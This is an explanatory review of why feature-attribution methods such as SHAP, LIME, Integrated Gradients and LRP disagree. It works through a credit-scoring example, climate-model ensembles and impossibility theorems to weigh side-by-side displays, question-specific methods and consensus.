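One of the two case studies uses the German Credit data. All three attribution methods and the rules associated savings below 100 Deutschmarks with bad credit risk. TreeSHAP and LIME indicated that being young raised the risk and that several middle-to-older age ranges lowered it, whereas KernelSHAP showed little effect of age except for the youngest applicants. For the "other instalment plans" feature, the three attribution methods agreed but the rules showed the opposite effect, a conflict that a display of attributions alone would not have shown.

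The other case study, on ice in clouds, uses five months of output from a weather model called ICON and matching observations. The random forest classified 2,148 events by whether ice appeared in both sources, only in the weather model or only in the observations. The three attribution methods showed the same general pattern and differed mainly in intensity. The rule counts were harder to reconcile with them. For example, an event's minimum height appeared in many rules for all three classes, but its attributions were mostly faint. Each rule adds one to the count however many cases it affects, so a large square doesn't imply a large effect. Users who don't know this could mistake the difference for a contradiction.

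Two visualisation experts and one expert in meteorological data tried the tool in individual interviews. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction". The meteorological specialist found it harder to connect the rules with the attributions. The study did not compare the tool with any other display or measure whether it improved decisions, and it included no loan officers or applicants.

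### Effort, choice and weak methods

A side-by-side display takes more effort to read than a summary. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they were so demanding to evaluate. Conflicting explanations could make evaluation even harder, and experiments have tested how people respond to them.

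The simplest remedy is to show a few methods that answer clearly different questions. Two columns, removal and gradient times input, were enough to find the right advice for the loan applicant. An engineer who wants to study interactions might prefer removal and Shapley values.

Each column also needs a plain label for the question it answers. Bove and colleagues suggest factual descriptions of explanation methods, based on the "model cards" that document a model's uses and limits. For the loan applicant, the labels could read as follows.

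| Method | Question it answers | Open accounts (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | How steeply does the score rise with this figure from where it is now? | +5 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much would this figure contribute if the whole file grew evenly from empty? | +0.5 |
| Shapley values | How much does this figure add on average if the file fills up in random order? | −0.5 |
| Removing one feature | How does the score compare with what it would be without this figure? | −1 |

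With these labels, +5 and −1 no longer seem contradictory. But the labels for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are hard to connect to anything an applicant might do, which is a reason to leave those columns out of the applicant's version.

Readers may also pick the result they like. Bove and colleagues report that some users choose between conflicting explanations by how popular the method is, and an officer or lender with an interest in the outcome can deliberately choose the one that suits them. Labels make this easier to challenge. If an officer cites the +5 to show that having accounts counted against the applicant, anyone can see from the label that the number describes a small change from the current position.

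Equal columns can also make a poor method look as reliable as a good one, as when an unstable LIME result appears beside an exact Shapley value. Morgan wants to display the range of "responsible" expert judgement, so someone has to decide which experts qualify. A tool could run each sampling-based method several times and leave out any result whose sign keeps changing, but a stable method can still misrepresent the model.

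Disagreement can also trigger further checks, so that the reader doesn't have to resolve it alone. Bove and colleagues cite work that used disagreement between explanations as a starting point for auditing a model. But most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed had often encountered disagreement, and people learn to ignore alerts when there are too many, so the trigger has to be selective. The rule of carrying each view through to the decision is a suitable filter. The tool would show a single answer when every method leads to the same choice, and separate columns when the choices differ.

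To answer the applicant's question about closing an account, the lender can also run the model again with fewer accounts. No such check can settle what else raised the risk, because the answer depends on how a method divides joint effects among the features. The lender has to decide what that question means before using any number to answer it.

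## The case for choosing one method to fit the question

Once the lender has decided what a question means, it may need only one method to answer it. Since the methods measure different things, a tool can find out what the person wants to know and show the result that fits. The applicant gets one clear answer instead of contradictory ones. The lender can also give a reason for its choice of method, which it can't do if it just uses its software's default.

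Research on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour, supports this approach. Its methods also produce incompatible rankings. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to different choices about which behaviour to attribute, what to do to each training example and how to assume the model would be retrained. It considers these choices a more fundamental cause than approximation error, the common explanation. In experiments on mislabelled data and language models, the choices significantly affected the quality of the results, and those that matched the behaviour of interest could pick out relevant examples that the default ones obscured.

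*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares what people usually want to learn from a family of methods with what those methods estimate. Feature attribution estimates either how sensitive the output is to changes near the input or how much a feature contributes relative to a baseline the analyst picked, and a refused applicant is unlikely to be asking about either.

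### What happens if the applicant closes some accounts?

The applicant in the credit example has a score of −1, and the lender refuses anyone above −1.5. With missed payments and repayment history unchanged, the score depends only on accounts:

f = 6a² − 7a

Suppose a = 1 in the model's scaled units stands for ten accounts. The table compares the model's actual scores with a straight-line forecast whose slope is the gradient, 5.

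| Accounts closed | a | Gradient forecast | Actual score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1 | −1 | Refused |
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.5 | −1.44 | Refused |
| 2 | 0.8 | −2 | −1.76 | Approved |
| 4 | 0.6 | −3 | −2.04 | Approved |
| 7 | 0.3 | −4.5 | −1.56 | Approved |
| 8 | 0.2 | −5 | −1.16 | Refused |
| 10 | 0 | −6 | 0 | Refused |

Removal compares having ten accounts only with having none, and it correctly gives the rise in score from −1 to 0 when all ten are closed. The gradient closely approximates the effect of having a tenth fewer accounts, which lowers the score to −1.44. But the cut-off is just below −1.44, so an applicant who relied on the gradient would close one account and be refused again. The score is lowest, at about −2.04, when a = 7/12 (about 0.58). None of the four attributions shows this minimum, or that closing two to seven accounts would win approval.

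The lender can produce any row by running the model again. Each what-if calculation is the removal method with a different baseline. With a baseline of six accounts instead of none, removal gives −1 − (−2.04) = 1.04, which is how far the score would fall if the applicant closed four accounts. This baseline comes from the applicant's own plan, so the result fits the question better than any attribution with a fixed baseline could.

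In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) make a more general recommendation to fit the method to the question. They argue that once someone has defined the task concretely, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. They also prove that the gradient always shows whether the output reacts to a sufficiently small change in a feature, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients may do no better than guessing.

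Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured what happens when explanations don't address the applicant's question. They trained models on three public credit datasets and listed up to four top features for each refused person. For a logistic regression on home-equity credit records, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no single feature that the person could change to win approval. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, lowered SHAP's figure only to 70.3%. The methods account for only part of these failures, because 41.0% of the refused people had a single feature that they could change to win approval. Another 36.8% would have had to change several at once, and 22.2% could do nothing, so even a perfect method could not have listed a feature that was enough by itself for these 59%.

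Cheon and colleagues propose an alternative called a responsiveness score, which is the share of a person's possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. The loan applicant can close between one and ten accounts, and six of those ten choices would lead to approval, so accounts score 0.6. Missed payments and repayment history score 0 because the applicant can't change them, although all four attribution methods rank them as the two largest. The applicant can't work out from a score of 0.6 how many accounts to close. The same problem arose with a model trained on real records, where one person using 99% of their available credit would be approved after reducing that to 66% but not to 55%. Cheon and colleagues suggest reporting the thresholds as well in such cases.

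What-if calculations can also mislead, because changing one feature may affect others. For example, closing old accounts might weaken the repayment history. If closing four accounts lowered h from 1 to 0.8, the score would be 6 × 0.36 − 7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = −1.2, and the lender would still refuse. The responsiveness score can include such side effects, but only if someone specifies them.

### What each person needs

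| Person | Question | What to show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Would closing accounts win approval? | What-if calculations | Yes, if the applicant closes two to seven |
| Applicant who disputes the missed payments | Would correcting the file win approval? | Removal of missed payments | Yes, the score would be −7 |
| Loan officer | Without which entry would the risk fall most? | Removal | Missed payments, by 6 points |
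| Engineer | How much does a small error in repayment history matter? | Gradient | A 1% error shifts the score by 0.07 |
| Auditor | How does the difference from an empty file divide among the features? | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | For accounts, −0.5 or +0.5 |

Direct calculation is better than any attribution when someone has a particular change in mind and the lender can run the model. It becomes impractical when nobody knows which change to try. With 20 features and ten possible values for each, testing every change to a single feature takes 180 runs. Changing two features at once takes another 15,390, and there are 10²⁰ combinations of values in all. The gradient gives the slope for every feature in one pass, which can help narrow down the changes to try. The auditor instead wants to know how to divide credit among the features, and no single change to the file would show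 that.

### Five choices behind an attribution

To match methods to questions, a designer needs a way to describe what each method measures. Sarpong and Commey use five choices, although most methods involve only some of them:

- The value function defines how the method fills in absent features.
- The reference is the baseline.
- The path is the route from the baseline to the input.
- The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count as nearby.
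- The conservation rule determines what quantity a method keeps constant as it works backwards through a network's layers.

A tool's designers still have to make these choices after settling on one method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, notes that different baselines can support different scientific questions.

Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who reports an attribution to state the choices behind it. In their sample report for a credit model, they name the output (the probability of default), the 14 features and the 1,000 reference records. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, which affects the Shapley values of both.

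They also give a four-step protocol for deciding whether two methods substantively disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or whole sentences.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

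The protocol would rule out many false alarms, such as a comparison between a method that explains a probability and one that explains a raw score. It works less well for the loan applicant. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values explain the same score with the same features and baseline, and both are calculated exactly, so +0.5 and −0.5 seem to count as a substantive disagreement. But the two methods take different paths from the baseline to the applicant's file. The protocol doesn't include the path, although Sarpong and Commey include it in their general principle about when disagreement is informative. If a designer adds the path to the protocol, very few disagreements can count as substantive, because two exact calculations that share every choice will normally give the same number.

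The principle itself also goes too far in saying that disagreement between methods that make different choices reflects those choices and not the model. An engineer who knows which choices differ can learn about the model from the disagreement. For example, removal and Shapley values test different sets of altered inputs, and the gap between their results showed that no feature in the credit model had an effect by itself.

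### A rule for choosing between approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reduce eight methods to a single recipe. Each one fits a simple linear model g to the original model f on altered copies of the input:

g* = the linear model with the smallest average ℓ(f, g) over the neighbourhood Z

Here Z is the set of altered copies with their probabilities, and ℓ measures the mismatch between either the outputs or the slopes of the two models. The methods differ mainly in their neighbourhoods.

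| Methods | Altered inputs in the neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Inputs a tiny distance away |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a variant of LIME) | Inputs with random noise of a chosen size |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled down very slightly |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole input scaled by any factor from 0 to 1 |
| LIME, KernelSHAP and removal | Inputs with some features switched off |

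Han and colleagues prove that if the model isn't linear, an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well will fit some other neighbourhood badly. In the credit example, the gradient forecast is nearly right when the applicant closes one account but off by 6 points when the applicant closes all ten. It is therefore futile to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues' rule is to choose a method that could recover the original model exactly if that model were linear. For continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, although Han and colleagues show how to modify Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to pass. For yes-or-no features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or removal. For other discrete features, none of the eight methods qualifies, and they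 advise designing a new one. Accounts and missed payments are counts, so a lender that applied the rule strictly couldn't use any of the four methods in the credit example.

Switching features on and off is unreliable for continuous features because a model can give the same output at both ends and vary in between. Han and colleagues use a sine wave to show this. In the credit example, removal has a milder form of the problem because it misses the dip between no accounts and ten.

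But the rule assumes a particular question. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for each missed payment and a customer has missed three. The gradient is 2, the effect of one more missed payment. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives 6, the effect of the three already missed. Both numbers are correct, but only the gradient passes the check. An officer explaining a past decision would probably want the 6 from Integrated Gradients.

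Han and colleagues showed that tests of attribution methods have the same bias, using a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zero, the methods that switch features off or scale the input did best, but when they added random noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The rule can narrow the list of methods, but someone still has to decide which changes to the input matter.

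### How climate researchers rank methods

Climate researchers who use neural networks face the same choice. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) propose using tests to choose a method. They trained two networks to name the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures. The maps came from 40 simulations by one climate model, covering 1920 to 2080.

For the year 2068, DeepSHAP and LRP-z gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, where the simulations contain a patch of cooling. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks. LRP-z, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. A researcher who ran only one method could have drawn opposite conclusions about how this region affected the prediction, depending on which one they ran.

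The procedure has three steps. Researchers decide which properties matter for their task, score each method on those properties, and choose by score or rank. Bommer and colleagues consider five properties:

- Robustness means that the explanation changes little when the input changes slightly.
- Faithfulness means that altering the features with high scores changes the prediction.
- Randomisation means that the explanation changes when someone scrambles the network's weights or asks about a different decade.
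- Complexity measures whether the explanation concentrates on a few features.
- Localisation measures whether high scores fall in a region the researchers expected to matter.

To make the tests comparable, they convert each result q into a skill score. When a perfect result is 0, the formula is

S = 1 − q / q_random

where q_random is the result for a random explanation. A method that does no better than random gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1.

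For the simpler network, all the methods were about equally robust, with scores from 0.85 to 0.93. LRP-z, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were the most faithful, with scores of up to 0.6. Using a procedure for finding the right method, Bommer and colleagues chose LRP-z, but it did worse on randomisation, so they advised running a second method, such as SmoothGrad, as well. The choice doesn't carry over to other networks, because the results for robustness, complexity and localisation changed with the type of network.

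The tests also suit some questions better than others. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that SmoothGrad was bound to do worse on faithfulness, because it measures sensitivity and the test is for contributions. Methods that multiply by the input, such as LRP-z, give zero to any place where the temperature equals its long-term average, however sensitive the network is to that place, so they would mislead a researcher who wanted to know what the network would predict if that place warmed. Localisation scores were low for every method, possibly because Bommer and colleagues had picked the wrong region. Researchers can use rankings like these to weed out poor methods once they have decided what to ask.

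### Unclear questions and several suitable methods

Many people don't arrive with a precise question. An applicant who asks "Why was I refused?" may want to correct a mistake, get approved next time or find out whether the lender was fair. The tool can ask what the person plans to do and offer a few choices in plain language. The wording of these choices is very important, because a person who picks the wrong one will get a clear answer to a different question. For a refused applicant, a sensible default is to show the what-if results for everything they can change.

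A method that seems to suit a question may still fail. On tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues found that gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better than guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature, and sometimes no better. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance which will happen without strong additional knowledge of the model and data. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, any attribution method that always points people to a change that works must sometimes change its attributions abruptly when the input barely changes. The best safeguard is to test the advice on the model before giving it to anyone.

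The approach is harder to defend when two methods suit the same question. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both answer the auditor's question, but they disagree about the sign for accounts. The auditor could object to Integrated Gradients because real files don't grow evenly from empty, or to Shapley values because they rely on files with a repayment history but no accounts. Neither objection is decisive. The tool should show both results unless the auditor has a reason to prefer one way of sharing joint effects.

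### When a finding depends on the method

In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) object to relying on a single method, even a carefully chosen one. They trained three neural networks on chest X-rays and checked how much each network's attribution maps changed during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The table shows how much the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning no change.

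| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. A developer could make either network look better by reporting only one method. Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal, because ResNet50V2 comes last with both methods. They tested only two methods, both gradient-based, and measured whether the maps stayed the same, not whether they were right.

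They reply to the view that one well-chosen method is enough. In their judgement, the field has no agreed criteria for matching methods to networks, and stability under one method doesn't show that explanations are stable in general. They partly accept that methods measure different things, but see this as another reason to use several. They allow claims based on one method, as long as the claim names the method and applies only to that method.

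Defenders of the question-first approach can accept that condition. If a hospital's software displays LayerCAM maps, the LayerCAM column shows how much those maps would have changed after fine-tuning. If the hospital instead wants to know whether fine-tuning changed what the network relies on, neither column answers that question. The hospital could cover the same areas of the same X-rays before and after fine-tuning and compare how much the network's output changes.

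## Whether agreement between methods is evidence of truth

Averages and consensus displays depend on the assumption that a result is more likely to be right if several methods produce it. Side-by-side displays and a single method chosen for the question don't require this, so it is the first point on which the four positions differ.

Researchers often treat agreement between attribution methods as evidence of truth. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS* uses Integrated Gradients and a related method, Gradient SHAP, to explain a model that tells schizophrenia from bipolar disorder using light-based measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. It places more confidence in the measurement channels that both methods pointed to. *XALIGN* argues more cautiously that agreement is evidence that the explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but doesn't prove that what the model has learned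 is correct or causal.

### A shared target and independent errors

Agreement between methods is evidence of truth only if the methods are meant to measure the same quantity and their errors are largely independent. For example, six thermometers that show the same temperature are good evidence of the temperature in a room, unless they hang in six different rooms or all came from one badly calibrated batch.

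A short calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose n results each have an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

s² · (r + (1 − r)/n)

With independent errors (r = 0), this is s²/n. The average of n correlated results is therefore only as accurate as the average of

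n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a figure called the effective number. For six methods with r = 0.6, it is 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5. Averaging the six reduces the typical error by 18%, compared with 59% if the errors were independent. Even a thousand such methods would be worth less than 1.7 independent ones.

Agreement on the sign of a feature's attribution is weaker evidence when the methods tend to make the same errors. Suppose each of six methods gives the right sign 80% of the time, and both signs are equally likely beforehand. If the methods' errors are independent and all six agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. If the six form two independent families of three whose members always agree, the odds are 4², or 16 to 1. If all six are copies of one method, the odds are 4 to 1.

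Researchers can't work out r from the results alone, because two copies of a bad method agree as completely as two perfect methods do. They also need cases where they know the right answer. The reliability score of Thackshanaramana B, for example, predicted whether a fifth model's explanation would agree with those of the first four. That helps a lender that may replace its model, but the fifth model can share the others' mistakes.

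The four methods in the credit example each compute a different quantity exactly, so there are no errors to cancel. When all four give missed payments a positive sign, they establish four separate facts about the model. The sign is then the same whichever of the four questions an applicant is asking, but the applicant may be asking one that none of the methods answers.

A second applicant has a slightly worse payment record, m = 1.25, and the same a = 1 and h = 1. The score is 0.5, so the lender refuses the loan. For accounts, gradient times input now gives +8, Integrated Gradients +1.5, Shapley values +0.25 and removal +0.5. A consensus display would show that the accounts raised the risk. If the applicant responded by closing all ten accounts, the score would be 0 and the lender would refuse again. Closing five would lower the score to about −1.63 and win approval. All four signs are correct,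 but their agreement doesn't help the applicant decide how many accounts to close.

### What agreement between climate models shows

Climate models do share a target, the future climate. Their weakness is that they aren't independent, because research centres borrow from each other. Norway's NorESM grew out of an American model, and Australia's ACCESS has used the British Met Office's atmosphere code. In 2013, Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman compared the temperature and rainfall that different models simulated and drew a family tree from the differences. Models from the same centre or with shared components ended up on neighbouring branches, and new models closely resembled their predecessors.

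Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 climate models were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent ones. In the formula for this effective number, a correlation of about 0.09 reduces 24 models to eight, so even weak dependence matters in a large ensemble.

Through several generations of climate models, most have shared a well-known error. They produce a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific, where observations show much less rain. A map of agreement between those models would show the extra rain as a robust result.

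Resemblance doesn't prove a shared error, though, since two accurate models also resemble each other. In a 2019 review of the problem, Gab Abramowitz and colleagues recommended that any correction for dependence between models be tested on data not used to make it. One way is to treat one model's simulated future as the real one and check how well the corrected ensemble predicts it.

In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether agreement between climate models might show that a prediction is likely to be true, that confidence in it should rise significantly, or that the evidence for it is more secure. Each conclusion follows under certain conditions. For instance, a prediction shared by every model is likely to be true if at least one of the models is probably right about it. Parker concluded that the arguments did not work for the climate models of the time and the predictions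 that interest scientists. Nobody had designed the set of models to cover every plausible possibility, and a model that matches the past climate well may be inaccurate in a much warmer one. The predictions may still be well supported by physics or observed trends, which is why the IPCC's confidence scale takes account of more than the number of models that agree.

The philosopher Corey Dethier describes Parker's scepticism as the apparent consensus in the literature and largely accepts it, but thinks agreement is a more plausible guide to the truth when the competing hypotheses exclude each other. It is unreliable when they can be true together, as overlapping ranges of warming can. By this standard, agreement that a feature raised the score instead of lowering it would count for more than agreement that the feature was important, since many features can be important at once.

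### Families of attribution methods

Attribution methods can be related too, and their formulas often show how. Sarpong and Commey list methods that look different but give the same results under certain conditions. For example, one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients as the changes in the input get smaller, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) equals gradient times input on a simple type of network.

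The two methods in the brain study are just as closely related. Gradient SHAP amounts to Integrated Gradients averaged over several baselines. It takes slopes at random points on the lines from those baselines to the input and multiplies them by each feature's change from the baseline. Agreement between the two therefore mainly shows that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of baseline, although the researchers call the methods complementary.

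Methods can also share software, and a bug in code that they all use could make them agree on the wrong attributions. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution methods on small networks, most of them built by hand so that the right attributions were known. One network had inputs that could not affect its prediction. Most methods handled these perfectly, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to Captum, a popular software library that applied a normalisation step at the wrong point, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. The disagreement revealed this bug because all the methods should have ignored those inputs.

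Even methods from different families can mislead people in the same way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises research on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what a model predicts but help it cancel noise. Suppose one column of a lender's data records each person's debts with a random reporting error, and a second column contains only that error. A good model subtracts the second column from the first. The second column is unrelated to whether anyone repays, yet Shapley values, LIME, Integrated Gradients and LRP would all give it some importance. An engineer would be right to conclude from this agreement that the model uses the column, but wrong to conclude that the column is associated with repayment.

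### Tests against known answers

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built an artificial climate to test attribution methods. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid boxes. Each box had its own curve that turned its temperature into a contribution to a regional climate value, such as rainfall, and the contributions added up to that value. They trained a neural network on 900,000 of the maps to predict the value, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the value's variation across the remaining maps.

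The eight methods they tested fell into three groups with similar results:

- Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, removal and LRP-z had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions.
- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad had an average correlation of almost zero.
- Deep Taylor decomposition and another version of LRP mixed up positive and negative contributions. On one map, they gave the Atlantic a positive contribution when its true contribution was negative.

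A researcher who ran two methods from any one of these groups would have seen them agree.

The good results in the first group depend partly on the design. The artificial climate has none of the joint effects that make the methods disagree about the loan applicant. Removal and Integrated Gradients would both be exactly right if applied to the true curves. Their correlation of only 0.8 therefore reflects differences between the network and the curves it was trained to match, an error that affects every method used to explain that network. The four methods are also similar to one another, because each multiplies the input by some version of the slope.

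The plain gradient did badly on the benchmark because it measures sensitivity, while the benchmark measures contributions. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defined importance differently and got the opposite result. It trained a network on artificial records with three features and defined the true importance of a feature as the change in output when the feature drops by one hundredth of its range. On a similarity score where 1 is perfect, the gradient reached 0.98, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME scored between 0.56 and 0.64. The change in output over such a small step is nearly proportional to the slope, which is what the gradient measures, so this test favours the gradient. Similar scores don't prove that the other four methods agreed with each other, but in a vote among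 all six methods tested, the best one would have had only its own vote.

For their image test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used silhouettes of artificial birds and defined the importance of a part, such as a wing or a beak, by how the output changed without it. The gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all scored about 0.38. The researchers say the scores were nearly identical because all three methods pass the output back through the network to the input.

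Lee and colleagues found a clearer case of related methods failing together. In one of their hand-built networks, some features can cancel the effects of others. DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all had a mean squared error of 0.175, while Shapley values estimated from random orders had an error of 0.055. Cancellation pushes the slopes inside the network to zero, so the three slope-based methods assign no importance to either feature. When they trained an ordinary network on the same task, the errors of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients fell to about 0.06, slightly below the 0.068 for Shapley values. The failure depends on how a network represents the cancellation, which users normally can't see.

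Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that reacted most reliably, removal assigned all of its attribution to the trigger, Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. In the less reliable version, all five methods assigned it less than 8% on average. A consensus display would probably have left out the trigger, even though they had trained the model to react to it.

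### A theorem about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that even when SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly, someone may learn nothing from them about what a model does near a particular input. The theorem concerns what anyone can infer from attributions that are complete and linear, and both methods have these properties. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

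The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously over some range around the applicant's value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to join any behaviour near the applicant to straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours near the applicant, such as a score that rises with the number of accounts and one that falls. Sensitivity is the rate at which their rule is guaranteed to detect a rising score, and specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to recognise a falling one. The theorem states that

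specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For example, a rule guaranteed to detect at least 80% of rising scores can't also be guaranteed to detect more than 20% of falling ones. Someone could match those guarantees by guessing, without looking at the attribution.

The credit example helps explain why. As a function of accounts alone, the applicant's score is 6a² − 7a. A simpler model with the score −a gives the same results for no accounts (0) and for the applicant's a = 1 (−1). With accounts as the only feature and a baseline of 0, any complete method must attribute −1 to accounts in both models, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly. But closing one of the ten accounts lowers the score to −1.44 in the first model and raises it to −0.9 in the second.

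Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution value and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has that behaviour and receives that value from every complete and linear method. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't disagree on such a model, so running the second method adds no information.

The theorem describes the worst case over all models in the family, and someone who knows more about the model can do better. If the model is linear, for example, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient or LIME, which aren't complete.

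The failures also occur outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues studied simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. If the baseline meets a certain condition, the attribution from any complete and linear method has the opposite sign to the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one about credit approval. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output reacted to it.

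*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a list of scores for single features can't represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features can represent them, which supports making coarser claims when features are closely linked.

### Agreement about parts of a language model

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested agreement by changing language models directly. They scored the importance of each row in the models' weight matrices. Each row produces one of the numbers that a layer passes on. They then set the 30% of rows with the lowest scores to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If the scores are right, perplexity should rise only a little. The table shows results for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

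| Rows set to zero | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Lowest under LRP | 830 |
| Lowest under Integrated Gradients | 97.8 |
| Lowest in a combined ranking of the two | 66.1 |
| Lowest when LRP is combined with scrambled Integrated Gradients ranks | 119 |
| Chosen by both methods | 10.7 |
| Chosen only by LRP | 28.0 |

The combined ranking beat both methods, and the rows that both methods chose did the least damage. The scrambled version controls for the effect of averaging alone. It did worse than the real combination, so agreement between the methods had some value. But it did far better than LRP alone, even though scrambled ranks contain no information about the rows, so most of the improvement over LRP didn't require agreement.

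The rows the methods disagreed about also carried information. Removing the rows that only LRP chose did less damage than following the combined ranking. Eswar and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing the rows ranked most important, so a better ranking should do more damage. In that test, removing the rows that only LRP chose raised perplexity to 3.3 million, compared with 1.5 million for the combined ranking. Both results held for a second model, Qwen3-8B.

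Rows that both methods chose did much worse in the reverse test on Qwen3-8B. Removing them raised perplexity to about 159,000, compared with 28 million for the combined ranking. In that model, strict agreement worked well for finding rows that could be removed with little harm, but poorly for finding the rows the model depended on.

The size of the sets may explain part of this. A set of rows that both methods choose, or that only one chooses, can be smaller than a full list, and removing fewer rows usually does less damage. That could have lowered the figures of 10.7 and 28.0, but it can't explain why removing the rows that only LRP ranked as most important did more damage than removing the combined ranking's top rows.

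Eswar and colleagues also checked whether a method that gives consistent rankings is reliable. Ranking rows by their average activity gave nearly the same order from 8 samples of text as from 128, with a rank correlation of 0.994, but removing the lowest-ranked rows still raised perplexity to about 140,000. LRP's rankings were the least stable of those compared, yet removing its lowest-ranked rows did far less damage.

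### How far the climate comparison holds

The comparison with climate models fits best when attribution methods estimate the same number in different ways. KernelSHAP and sampling from random orders both estimate Shapley values, but on the hand-built network with cancelling features, KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 and sampling had an error of 0.055. At least one of the estimates must have been poor, just as two climate models that predict different rainfall for the same place can't both be right. More samples or better software can narrow this kind of gap.

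A tool that runs four gradient-based methods and LIME provides closer to two independent pieces of evidence than five, because the four gradient-based methods are related. It should weight the methods by family, as climate researchers do when they give less weight to near-copies of a model.

Agreement between attribution methods is not comparable to agreement between climate models when the attribution methods measure different things. If 80% of climate models predict wetter winters, that is some evidence, perhaps weak, that winters will be wetter, because the models all estimate the same quantity. When 80% of attribution methods give a feature a positive sign, this shows only that 80% of the quantities chosen for the tool are positive. Adding methods to the tool doesn't bring their average closer to any true value.

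The other major difference is that anyone who can run the model can test a claim about it immediately. A lender, for example, can change the number of accounts in the input and see how the score changes. Climate scientists rely on agreement partly because they can't observe the year 2100, and they can check their models only against past climate data, which developers may already have used to adjust them.

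Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs such a test can take. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and an engineer wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random runs would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect over 90% of the time, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Such random tests are therefore impractical for whole images or long texts, where agreement between unrelated methods could help an engineer decide what to test first.

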